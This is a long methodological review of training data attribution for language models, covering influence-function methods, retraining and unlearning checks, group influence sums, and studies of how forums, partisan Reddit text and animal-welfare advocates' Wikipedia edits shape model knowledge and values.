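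Many of the apparent mistakes were documents that could plausibly have helped the model. For "the boy hurt himself", the top ten included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten named only one part of the fact and 19 per cent named both. Sentences about Paris that don't mention France make "Paris" a more probable answer, and Sindlinger and colleagues had removed many sentences that named only one part to make the model forget. Their precision measure still counts such sentences as misses, so it probably understates the methods' accuracy on facts.

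Other misses look like real errors. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1. A name contributes most of the gradient in a very short text, so after scaling it counts for more there than in a long article. On a forum with many one-line replies, the same scaling could rank "Free childcare now!" above a careful post that did more to teach the model the argument.

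The experiment used one random seed and small models and scored only a sample of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that attribution errors could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

### Retraining without the influential sentences

Retraining can show whether the apparent misses matter. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, excluded those that contained the phenomenon, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, which they call indirect evidence. For example, "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him" has no reflexive, but it can help a model learn when to write "him" rather than "himself".

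They then removed these 60,000 sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific, since removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

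Removing sentences that BM25 selected for shared words did less damage than removing the most influential sentences. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon directly also did less damage, in the five cases where the corpus had that many. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, direct examples made up less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences. The indirect evidence shared few words with the test sentences but much more of their structure. A relevance test that accepted only direct examples would therefore have rejected most of the sentences that retraining showed to be important.

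This is the best evidence so far that document scores can identify text on which a broad preference depends. But the result validates the 60,000 sentences only as a group, and many of them may have had no effect. Dai and colleagues also caution that the scores don't predict how large the effect of removal will be. Removal generally caused the largest losses where the models had barely learned the phenomenon. If values behave the same way, the methods would work best on the assistant's weak leanings, and removing the top documents would hardly change a strong leaning with thousands of overlapping sources.

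### Facts and reasoning in larger models

Grosse and colleagues could not retrain their models of up to 52 billion parameters, so they compared their estimates with the small adjustment that influence functions approximate, then read the top passages to see if they made sense. In one query, an assistant refused to trade a little harm for more helpfulness and warned of "a race to the bottom". The top passage for the smallest model merely contained that phrase, while the top passage for the largest discussed how to design an AI agent's goals safely. In another query, the assistant played along with a user who had asked for false answers, and the largest model's top 50 passages included political satire and parodies of public figures.

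These examples come closest in the early work to tracing a persona, and they follow the same pattern as the shutdown example. But Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages in which a few tokens accounted for nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. The examples they show therefore probably look more sensible than the raw rankings. They didn't know whether the passages they left out were errors or real influences.

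They also found that influence spreads over many documents. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, few passages scored above 0.1, which corresponds to making the whole answer about 10 per cent more probable. A list of ten documents can therefore show what kind of text contributed to an answer while leaving out most of the documents that contributed.

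Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, searching the whole training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 against TrackStar's 0.34, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model. In the tail-patch test, TrackStar's top passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar retrieved.

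However, the tail-patch test favors TrackStar, because TrackStar's scores approximate the effect of a small training step, which is nearly what the test measures. BM25 doesn't use the model at all. The result shows that whether a passage states a fact and how much it changes the model are different properties, but it isn't independent evidence that the model would have lacked the fact without the passages TrackStar retrieved.

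The top passages often supported an answer indirectly. One gave a person's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess for the person's native language. Others had no apparent connection to the fact, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. TrackStar's top passages contained the fact more often as models got larger and were trained for longer. This fits the pattern Grosse and colleagues saw, since a larger model that relies more on meaning than on matching words should rely more on text that contains the fact.

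Tests on small collections can also overstate a method's accuracy. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older method, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 with about 300 candidates per fact but 0.001 with 19.6 million. An investigator who tests a method on a few hundred forum posts will learn little about its accuracy on the full web.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared factual questions with simple maths questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 80 questions for each model and a sample of 5 million training documents. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For maths, the figures were 7 per cent and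 zero, although many answers to individual steps were elsewhere in the sample.

The top documents for maths mostly showed how to solve the same kind of problem. When the models calculated the slope of a line, for example, the influential documents included code and textbook solutions with different numbers. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others. This was mostly not true of control questions, which looked similar but required no reasoning. Values could show the same pattern. If a model has learned to favour equal starts for children, documents that support its answer on childcare should also support its answers on school meals and university fees.

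Ruis and colleagues also counted where the influential documents came from. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied ten times as many of the top documents for reasoning as its share of the corpus would predict. This comes close to tracing an ability to a group of communities, but it doesn't show that Stack Exchange helped on balance, because similar patterns appeared among the documents that made the answers less probable. A site can be over-represented at both ends of the ranking if its documents simply have strong effects.

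The sample left out most of the training data, and a few rare documents outside it could have had more influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic. They also ignored the influence of the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. This omission is a bigger problem for studying values, which can change a great deal in post-training.

### How far the methods agree

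If several methods gave high influence scores to documents from the same forum, the result would at least not depend on one approximation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and scored 1,000 random training documents from each. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

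Methods of the same type agreed to some extent, but methods of different types agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The pattern was similar across models. An investigator who shortlists documents by embeddings and then ranks them by gradients may therefore have already discarded the documents that gradients would have ranked first.

The results for plain gradients and full influence functions are harder to interpret. Their rankings also had negligible correlation on average, yet Schoenegger and Roth could often predict from one method's scores which of two documents the other would rank higher. They conclude that the methods agree about the relative importance of documents, but their prediction used a separately fitted weight for each query, which could be negative. Predicting 75 per cent of pairs correctly therefore corresponds to a rank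 correlation (Kendall's τ) of either 0.5 or −0.5. If the sign varies between queries, the average correlation can be near zero even though most pairs are predictable. In that case, the methods rank documents in roughly opposite orders for some queries, and one method could identify a forum as the main support for an answer while the other identifies it as the main opposition.

Agreement was also weak on the kind of data that matters for an assistant's character. On the general instruction data for OLMo 2, one gradient method predicted 56 per cent of the influence functions' choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did 11 to 20 percentage points better on the other datasets, which covered maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing.

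Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the top documents, so their comparison can't show which method was right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim. For example, a developer who wanted to blame a forum for an assistant's politics might try several methods and publish only the results that implicated the forum.

### Small models as stand-ins

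Retraining tests are practical mainly on small models, so their value depends on whether the same data matters in large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of various sizes on ten datasets, six of them from single sources such as Wikipedia. They checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss on a test also did so for a model with 760 million parameters. The correlation was generally high even for small models trained with 175 times less compute. With 370 times less, it became weak on two of the six tests, both of which involved question answering. Small models could be informative about the larger one even when their own answers were no better than guesses.

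This is encouraging for questions about whole sources, but the ten datasets differed far more than two parenting forums do. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the transfer of document-level scores only on image classifiers. Scores from a model a thousand times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour nearly as well as its own scores did, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively, neither of which is high. Small models may be good stand-ins partly because large models' scores are not very accurate either, though random variation between training runs also lowers the linear datamodeling scores.

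The rankings that Grosse and colleagues examined suggest the opposite, since small and large models had very different top passages for the same answer. The two findings are compatible if a source has a similar overall effect at both sizes but different documents within it produce that effect. An investigator could then use a small model to compare forums with newspapers, but should be wary of using it to identify the individual posts responsible. For values, even comparing sources is uncertain, because a small model may give no consistent answers to trace.

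### From facts to style and opinions

A persona is partly style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then looks for training passages on which the two copies' losses differ most.

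A single training step with the 20 passages each method ranked highest for a text changed that text's probability by an average of 471 per cent for DABGO, 259 per cent for an embedding method and 61 per cent for TrackStar. Random passages changed it by 43 per cent. The embedding method did better than DABGO when only one passage was used, so the style seems to depend on many passages together. However, the measure counts decreases as well as increases, so a passage that made the text less likely would also count as a success. Berdoz and colleagues confirmed the result by retraining, but for only four generated texts.

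The test also doesn't separate style from subject. In one example, the prompt came from a novel about the American Civil War, and DABGO's top passage was a first-person battle scene from the same book. The passage and the prompt shared a war, a narrator and a plot as well as an author's style. To trace an assistant's tone to a forum, researchers would need passages in the same tone on other subjects, and passages on the same subject in other tones.

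Tests on opinions are rarer. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 biased instructions about each of several subjects, such as Joe Biden, to a clean fine-tuning set. One of them describes Biden's diplomacy and then adds that critics see it as "more about optics than effective change". Training on these examples made the model more negative about the subjects, so the researchers know which examples an attribution method should find. But a few dozen new examples in a small dataset are much easier to find than a view that appears in millions of web pages.

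Influence scores worked less well for toxic language, which is also a tendency across many answers. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages.

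Scoring individual tokens worked much better. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the gradients of non-toxic answers and penalised the model during training for the highest-scoring clusters, about 2 per cent of tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, and tokens selected with the small model also worked for a billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement may come from the penalty, which is a stronger measure than leaving text out. Still, a few sentences in a long forum thread may shape a value even if the thread's overall score mostly reflects something else.

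Even a correct influence score may measure a different effect from the one an investigator cares about. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that, in an attribution study of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, concrete statements about companies' commitments had more total influence on a model's predictions than evaluative scorecards. In the paper's own tests, evaluative and moralised text changed how models reason about animals more than concrete descriptions did. The two studies used different texts, so their results don't contradict each other, but documents that change what a model predicts about companies may not be those that change how it weighs animal suffering.

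The grammar results are the best reason to expect influence scores to work for values. A grammatical preference, like a value, shows up as a tendency across many sentences and is learned from text that doesn't state it outright. Paired answers for and against a policy would also provide the contrast that improved the rankings for some kinds of grammar.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows in advance which documents lead a model to favor equality, whereas linguists can define a reflexive and say which sentence is correct. If a page about school sports ranks highly for an answer on childcare, an investigator can't tell from reading it whether it affected what the model says about fairness or is noise. Values also have more overlapping sources, and post-training changes them in ways that most of these tests left out. On present evidence, a high score is a good reason to include a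 document in a retraining experiment, but a poor basis for deciding how much credit or blame its authors deserve.

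## Summing influence over a whole community

A forum or an editing campaign influences a model through hundreds or thousands of documents, and the score of any single document is unreliable. Researchers therefore average or add up the scores of a whole group. Suppose each post on a parents' forum raises an assistant's support for public childcare by 0.5 units, but a typical score is off by 20 units in either direction. A single post's score is then nearly useless. But if the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 posts has a typical error of 20/√10,000, or 0.2, which is small enough to detect the posts' positive effect.

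Averaging doesn't remove errors that the documents share. If a method overrates every document that mentions nurseries by 3 units, the average over those documents will be 3 units too high, however many there are. A shared subject can cause this kind of error. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a test on Pythia that compared the gradients of training examples with those of test texts on one subject, such as science. Early in training, examples on the same subject received far more than their share of the highest scores. Those scores may correctly measure how the model learns to predict scientific text, but a childcare forum could score highly on answers about childcare for the same reason, whatever views its members expressed.

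### Average and total influence

Suppose the forum has 100,000 posts with an average influence of 2 units, and newspapers supply 10 million articles with an average of 0.5. The totals are

forum: 100,000 × 2 = 200,000

newspapers: 10,000,000 × 0.5 = 5,000,000

On average, a forum post has four times the influence of a newspaper article, but the newspapers together have 25 times the influence of the forum. A developer with room for another thousand documents should compare the averages when choosing a source, but the totals are needed to explain where the assistant's support for public childcare came from or to divide a payment between the two sources.

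The average also depends on what counts as one document. Dolma stores every Reddit comment separately, while a web crawl stores a page containing a whole thread as one document. Grouping the forum's posts ten to a page would raise its average from 2 to 20 without changing its total. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, but it can change the comparison. If posts have 100 tokens and articles have 1,000, the forum's influence per thousand tokens is 20 and the newspapers' is 0.5, so the forum's average goes from four times the newspapers' to forty times.

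Both figures also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose 60,000 of the forum's posts support public childcare and score 5 each, while 40,000 oppose it and score −2.5 each. The average is still 2 and the total 200,000, the same as for a forum where all 100,000 posts score 2. Removing either forum should change this answer equally, but only the second forum as a whole agrees with the assistant. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, here 300,000 and −100,000, shows the difference.

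Adding up scores treats each document's effect as independent of the others, although posts on one forum often repeat each other. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. They sum the parameter changes that removing each document would cause, which gives a combined change δ, and then estimate

change in f = ∇fᵀ δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

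where H_f describes how f, the measured behaviour, curves as the parameters change. The first term is the ordinary sum of scores. The second grows with the square of δ, so it matters most when many documents push the model in the same direction. It requires only the combined change, so nobody has to compare the 5 billion pairs of posts in a forum of 100,000.

In tests on six combinations of datasets and small models, none of them language models, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining much better than simple sums did. But the correction fixes only part of the error. In the earlier example with ten numbers, removing all five 1s raises the loss on a new 1 by 0.375. The simple sum gives 0.125, and the corrected estimate is 0.156. The correction improves the estimate of how the loss responds to a change in the parameters, but most of the error in this example comes from the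 estimate of how far the parameters move.

Summed influences are still useful for comparing groups, since they tend to rank groups well even when they underestimate each group's effect. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* suggests using these sums to study what a single crowdworker contributed to a dataset, which is much like studying what one community contributed to a corpus.

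### Which web text supports social reasoning

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues applied group influence to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (June 2026). They removed duplicates from the model's pretraining mix, which left 1.26 billion documents, and used classifiers to sort 1.1 billion of these by topic and format. Pairing 24 topics, such as politics and literature, with 24 formats, such as news articles and question-and-answer forums, gave 576 groups. They sampled 10,000 documents from each group, except the 17 smallest, from which they took nearly every document. The sample totaled 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

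They then used TrackStar to score every document for its influence on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA has questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions that require reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU and test knowledge of the social sciences and of science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). For each test, Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores in each group and expressed the result in standard deviations above or below the mean of all 576 groups. A test's profile is its set of 576 numbers.

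The profile for SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, differed from the others. Its correlation was only 0.06 with the profile for MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. Customer support was the most helpful format for SocialIQA, while technical documentation was the most helpful for the other three tests. News articles scored below average on all four.

The paper gives two ranges for the correlations among the other three tests, 0.76 to 0.86 in the text and 0.53 to 0.86 in two figure captions. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), repeats the higher range. Another number in the paper indicates that the lower range is right. Matlin and colleagues calculate how far SocialIQA stands apart by subtracting its average correlation with the other three tests from the average correlation among those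 three, and they get 0.52. SocialIQA's average is 0.12, so the average among the other three must be about 0.64. That is impossible if the lowest of the three correlations is 0.76, but it fits the lower range if the third correlation is about 0.54. The other tests therefore resemble one another less than the text suggests, although still more than they resemble SocialIQA.

Much of the remaining difference comes from a single group, customer support pages about literature, which the paper describes as book-club questions and answers. These texts average only 245 words. The group is 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and below it for the other three tests. It accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, since its squared score is 256 and the squares of all 576 standardised scores add up to 576. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the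 other tests to between 0.34 and 0.37. It would also cut the literature topic's advantage for SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge from 0.91 to about 0.17 standard deviations. Matlin and colleagues write that the pattern isn't driven by one group, and social reasoning does still differ from the other tests without this group, but by considerably less.

### The unlearning check

To check whether the high-scoring documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. For each topic and test, they made the base model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents and, in a comparison run, 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds and calculated how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the high-scoring documents. The table gives the median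 difference in percentage points.

| Test | Extra accuracy lost | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM and indistinguishable from zero for MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. The SocialIQA result is good evidence that the scores can find useful documents within a topic. It doesn't test comparisons between topics, because both sets of documents in each pair came from the same topic.

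In a smaller experiment that does compare topics, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget documents from each topic in turn, then tested it on hints, social blunders and other situations that require understanding what people think. Forgetting documents about social life did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about 12 points on the main measure. Yet social life had only a middling influence score for these questions, and influence and damage were almost uncorrelated across the 24 topics. The damage estimate is very imprecise because it rests on just nine results. Still, an investigator who ranked communities by average influence could easily miss the one the model depended on most.

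### From topics to communities and values

Because Matlin and colleagues took about the same number of documents from each group, they measured each group's average influence. The largest group has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. There are about 34,000 customer support pages about literature, or roughly one in 32,000 of the sorted documents. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the groups by their number of tokens, large groups of technical text and tutorials contributed most to SocialIQA instead. Equal sampling suits their aim of comparing kinds of text, since a proportional sample would have contained too few documents from many groups, but it can't show which groups contributed most to the model.

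Readers also can't calculate the totals by multiplying the published scores by the size of each group, because standardising the scores removes the zero point. In the childcare example, the averages of 2 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.25, so the forum would be 0.75 above the mean and the newspapers 0.75 below. Multiplying by 10 million articles would then give the newspapers a large negative total, although they contributed 5 million units of support. Adding up TrackStar scores has a further problem, because they leave out the size of each document's effect.

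The 576 groups aren't communities either. The group for question-and-answer forums about social life could include a forum for new parents and one for people who never want children, and a single community may post in several formats. Wikipedia is missing because Matlin and colleagues didn't sort it by topic and format. Someone with the scores for individual documents could regroup them by website with little extra work, but the sample contains fewer than one in 200 of the unique documents, so a forum with 20,000 pages would have about 90 in it on average. The project page also says that the team is withholding the individual scores, and the paper explains that releasing only group figures reduces the risk of exposing particular texts.

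Studying the whole corpus this way would take far more compute than the project used. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or more than four years on one Nvidia H200, and about 20,000 of those hours were spent computing the documents' gradients. At the same rate, computing gradients for all 1.26 billion documents would take more than 4 million GPU-hours.

The tests also measure abilities, not values, because every question has a correct answer. Matlin and colleagues scored documents for several moral tests, but these count correct answers too. A model can correctly identify which of two acts most people would call unfair and still give fairness little weight when it advises someone. None of the moral tests had a matching unlearning check. The project's replications on two other open-corpus models are still in progress, so we don't yet know whether even the findings about abilities apply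 beyond Olmo 3.

### Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates

*Small edits, large models*, by Jasmine Brazilek, Maria Navas and Alexa Gnauck, comes closest to tracing a community's influence on values. It examines the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and institutions. The group's records list 125 edits to 115 articles, including those on McDonald's and the African Development Bank. Wikipedia's revision histories show what each edit added, so the researchers knew which text came from the community. They conclude that the campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address".

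Their first experiment used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. From 31 of the articles, they took 36 pairs of sections, one on animal welfare and the other of similar length on something else, such as the company's history. They scored all 72 sections on 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The animal-welfare sections filled 68.0 per cent of the top five places for the welfare questions and 51.7 per cent for the others, where chance would give 50 per cent.

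Pairing sections from the same article helps rule out differences between well-known and obscure companies, but the paired sections still differ in subject as well as in who wrote them. A passage about caged hens should be more relevant to a question about hens than a passage about store locations, whoever wrote it. The experiment also used a finished model, Llama, whose training data isn't public. The scores estimate how the sections would affect Llama, but they don't show that it trained on them.

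For the MAGIC experiment, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 236 passages. Half were the campaign's edits, with seven empty records removed, and half were random passages from other Wikipedia articles. In all five runs, each with a different training order, the ten most influential passages for the welfare questions were all campaign edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. The average difference in influence between the two halves was 6 to 30 times larger for the welfare questions than for the others.

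A random ranking would fill the top ten with campaign edits in only about 1 in 1,250 runs, so these results are not a matter of luck. MAGIC's predictions also agreed perfectly with the results of retraining without subsets of the passages. However, the random passages weren't about animal welfare, and they mostly wouldn't have mentioned the companies and politicians in the questions, whereas the edits often contained the answers. MAGIC may therefore have measured the effect of the passages correctly without showing that it mattered who wrote them.

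The last experiment compared the perplexity of a model fine-tuned only on the campaign's edits with that of a model fine-tuned only on the random passages. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
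|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on campaign edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper reports that training on the edits lowered perplexity on animal-welfare text by 32 per cent compared with the model trained on random passages. Compared with the original model, the reduction was 29 per cent. Training on the random passages lowered perplexity on random text by 26 per cent, although no campaign had chosen them, so most of the effect is what one would expect from fine-tuning on any text. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but the methods section mentions no such split and says that the models were tested on the two sets of text. If these were the training passages, part of the improvement comes from memorising them.

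### Why the choice of control matters

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck say they used unrelated passages because earlier versions of the edited articles would have shared companies and some subject matter with the edits, making the two sets harder to separate. They also argue that the non-welfare questions rule out differences in quality, since better-written passages would have ranked higher for every question. That reasonably answers worries about quality, but a test of whether a particular community made a difference should compare texts that are hard to separate by topic. If the difference disappears when both sets are about animal welfare, it was due to topic.

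The paper concedes that distinguishing the campaign's framing from the subject in general would require animal-welfare text by other writers. It also concedes that the experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot says in conversation. A model could get better at predicting sentences about cage-free eggs without giving animals any more weight when someone asks what to buy.

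The researchers nevertheless argue that the campaign has already influenced the leading commercial models, with its effect diluted only two to five times compared with their experiments. They start from the 15 trillion tokens that such a model might train on, about 15 times as many as a small model. They divide that ratio by nine, because developers may give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and train on it three times, which leaves a dilution of about 1.7. But in the experiments, the edits made up half or all of the passages in a small fine-tuning set, rather than being spread through a trillion tokens. If the 118 edits average 300 tokens, they would make up only about one in 47 million of the large model's training tokens, even with the ninefold weighting. The effect may not shrink in proportion, but the experiments don't support an estimate of two to five times.

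They also point out that the same corporate pledges and criticisms appear in news reports and press releases, which would reinforce the edits and could well strengthen what a model learns about the companies. The overlap also makes the model less dependent on the campaign, since much of the information would still appear elsewhere without it.

Some of the researchers have an interest in the result. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which combines AI research with animal advocacy. The paper discloses its authors' affiliations with animal-welfare organisations, and the data and models are available on request. These affiliations are no reason to doubt the measurements, but the paper also recommends editing Wikipedia as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

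*Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek's follow-up with Harper Dunn, tested MAGIC on pairs of short passages about the same animal-welfare topic that differed in only one feature, such as whether they used moral vocabulary. As Brazilek and Dunn increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the effects that MAGIC found shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They think the method succeeded earlier because the Wikipedia study compared entirely different topics.

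Their perplexity results were also misleading. Training on passages with moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, but these passages also contained more words typical of animal-welfare writing, such as "cruelty", and the effect disappeared when they controlled for this. The model had learned the subject's vocabulary rather than a stance on it. Their passages were only about 140 characters long, and each pair differed much less than the writing of two real communities would. A campaign could therefore still have an effect of its own, but the methods in the Wikipedia study couldn't distinguish it from the effect of the topic.

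### A control with the same topic and site

The missing comparison is with animal-welfare passages on Wikipedia by editors outside the campaign. An investigator could find these passages through revision histories and exclude any that campaign members later changed. Each campaign edit should be paired with an outside passage of similar length, date and subject. For example, the campaign's passage on one restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens could be paired with an outside editor's passage on a different chain's promise. The paired facts should also be about equally common elsewhere on the web, so that the model is equally likely to have learned them from other pages.

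Using the same site matters because Wikipedia's rules limit how editors can write. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* (2026) summarizes the study on the forum LessWrong. A reader there objected that an encyclopedia shouldn't be a propaganda tool, and a reply on behalf of the project said the edits use neutral language and reliable sources. If so, the campaign's edits may differ from other edits mainly in which facts they add. Comparing them with advocacy blogs would mix that difference with the difference between a blog and an encyclopedia.

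The investigator would then fine-tune three copies of a model on equal amounts of text: one on the campaign's edits, one on the other editors' passages and one on Wikipedia text about unrelated subjects. The third copy is necessary because fine-tuning itself can weaken a value. In the follow-up, Llama often favoured animals less after training on a small set of passages, even when those passages were of the kind that supported animal welfare best. An investigator who compared the campaign's copy only with the original model could therefore blame the campaign for a decline that any narrow set of text would have caused.

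The questions should be about companies and people that appear in none of the training text, since otherwise one set may contain the answers. To measure values, the investigator could use the 50 questions from *Assert, don't describe*. Each has two answers in nearly the same vocabulary, one that puts animal welfare first and one that puts something else first, and the investigator records which answer the model assigns the higher probability. For example, both answers about octopus farming describe the animals as sentient and mention harm to their welfare, but only one concludes that the farming is unethical. If the model can hold a conversation, the investigator could also use ANIMA, a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) released in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Separate factual questions would show what the model had learned about the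 companies.

Suppose the copy trained on unrelated text favours animal welfare in 50 per cent of its answers, the copy trained on the other editors' passages in 60 per cent, and the copy trained on the campaign's edits in 62 per cent. The topic then accounts for 10 points and the campaign for 2. To test whether 2 points is more than noise, the investigator could pool the campaign's and the other editors' passages, divide the pool at random into two equal halves, and train a copy on each half. If 19 random divisions all produced differences smaller than 2 points, the chance of that happening if the two sets of passages had the same effect would be 1 in 20.

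| Result for expressed values | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The campaign's edits and the other editors' passages have the same effect, and both have more than unrelated text | Text on this topic changes the model's values, and it makes no difference which community wrote it |
| The campaign's edits have a larger effect than the other editors' passages | The campaign's choice of facts or wording has an effect of its own |
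| The other editors' passages have a larger effect | The campaign's text is less persuasive to the model than ordinary Wikipedia text on the topic |
| Neither differs from unrelated text | This amount of text doesn't change the model's values, although it may still teach the model facts |

If the campaign's edits had the larger effect, a further experiment could test whether the facts or the wording caused it. Editors outside the campaign would rewrite its passages using the same facts, and the investigator would train another copy of the model on the result. The effect came from the campaign's choice of facts if it remained in the new copy, and from the wording if it disappeared.

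Fine-tuning would still not show whether the edits had influenced a model during pretraining, when they were a tiny part of the data. Readers of *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* (2026) on another forum suggested two ways to study this. The first was to compare a model's knowledge of claims that are on Wikipedia with its knowledge of claims that aren't, matched by how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. The second was to find a model that had trained on about half of the edits and test it on all of them. Open corpora make the second idea practical. Dolma's copy of Wikipedia dates from 20 March 2023, so a model trained on it could have seen only edits made before then. But both ideas test whether the model learned a fact from Wikipedia. They would need the same-topic control to show whether the campaign affected its values.

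Even if the campaign's edits had the same average effect on the model as other editors' passages, their total influence could be large if the campaign had written most of the animal-welfare passages on Wikipedia. We would still need to know how many of those passages other editors would have written anyway, which depends on the history of the articles and can't be determined by experiments on a model.

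## Adding or removing a community's text

Influence scores estimate how a change in the training data would affect a model. Researchers can test this directly by changing the data, training the model and questioning it. Adding a community's text tests whether that text is sufficient to make the model express a value, and removing it tests whether the text is necessary. Researchers have mostly tested sufficiency, because removing text from pretraining requires training a new model.

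### Partisan news and subreddits

The best-known early test is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, in which extra training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa from the conservative to the liberal side of the Political Compass Test's social scale. The researchers built six corpora of similar size: left, centre and right versions of both news and Reddit text. They took the partisan subreddits from published lists and removed hateful posts with a classifier. After the extra training, the models responded to the test's 62 statements, which it uses to score social and economic views from −10 to 10.

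Training on Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90. News text changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model towards the extremes. The scores are indirect, because the researchers had RoBERTa fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "refute". A corpus full of arguments could make "refute" more likely whichever side its writers took.

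Each Reddit corpus also pooled many subreddits. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) came closer to testing single communities. They used 13 subreddits, such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives, where anyone may ask a question but only members of a certain group should answer. They paired post titles with the most upvoted short replies to create up to 20,000 training examples for each of 11 groups. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each group, which adds a small set of parameters to Llama 2 and leaves the original model unchanged.

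The adapters gave recognisably different answers. On stricter gun laws, the liberal adapter's answer supported a national registry and the conservative adapter's supported more guns. But both adapters gave answers in favour of stricter immigration policies. Haller and colleagues chose between versions of the model mainly by reading their answers, and their numerical test doesn't show a clear political split. The liberal adapter's completions were negative about liberalism 26 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the conservative adapter's.

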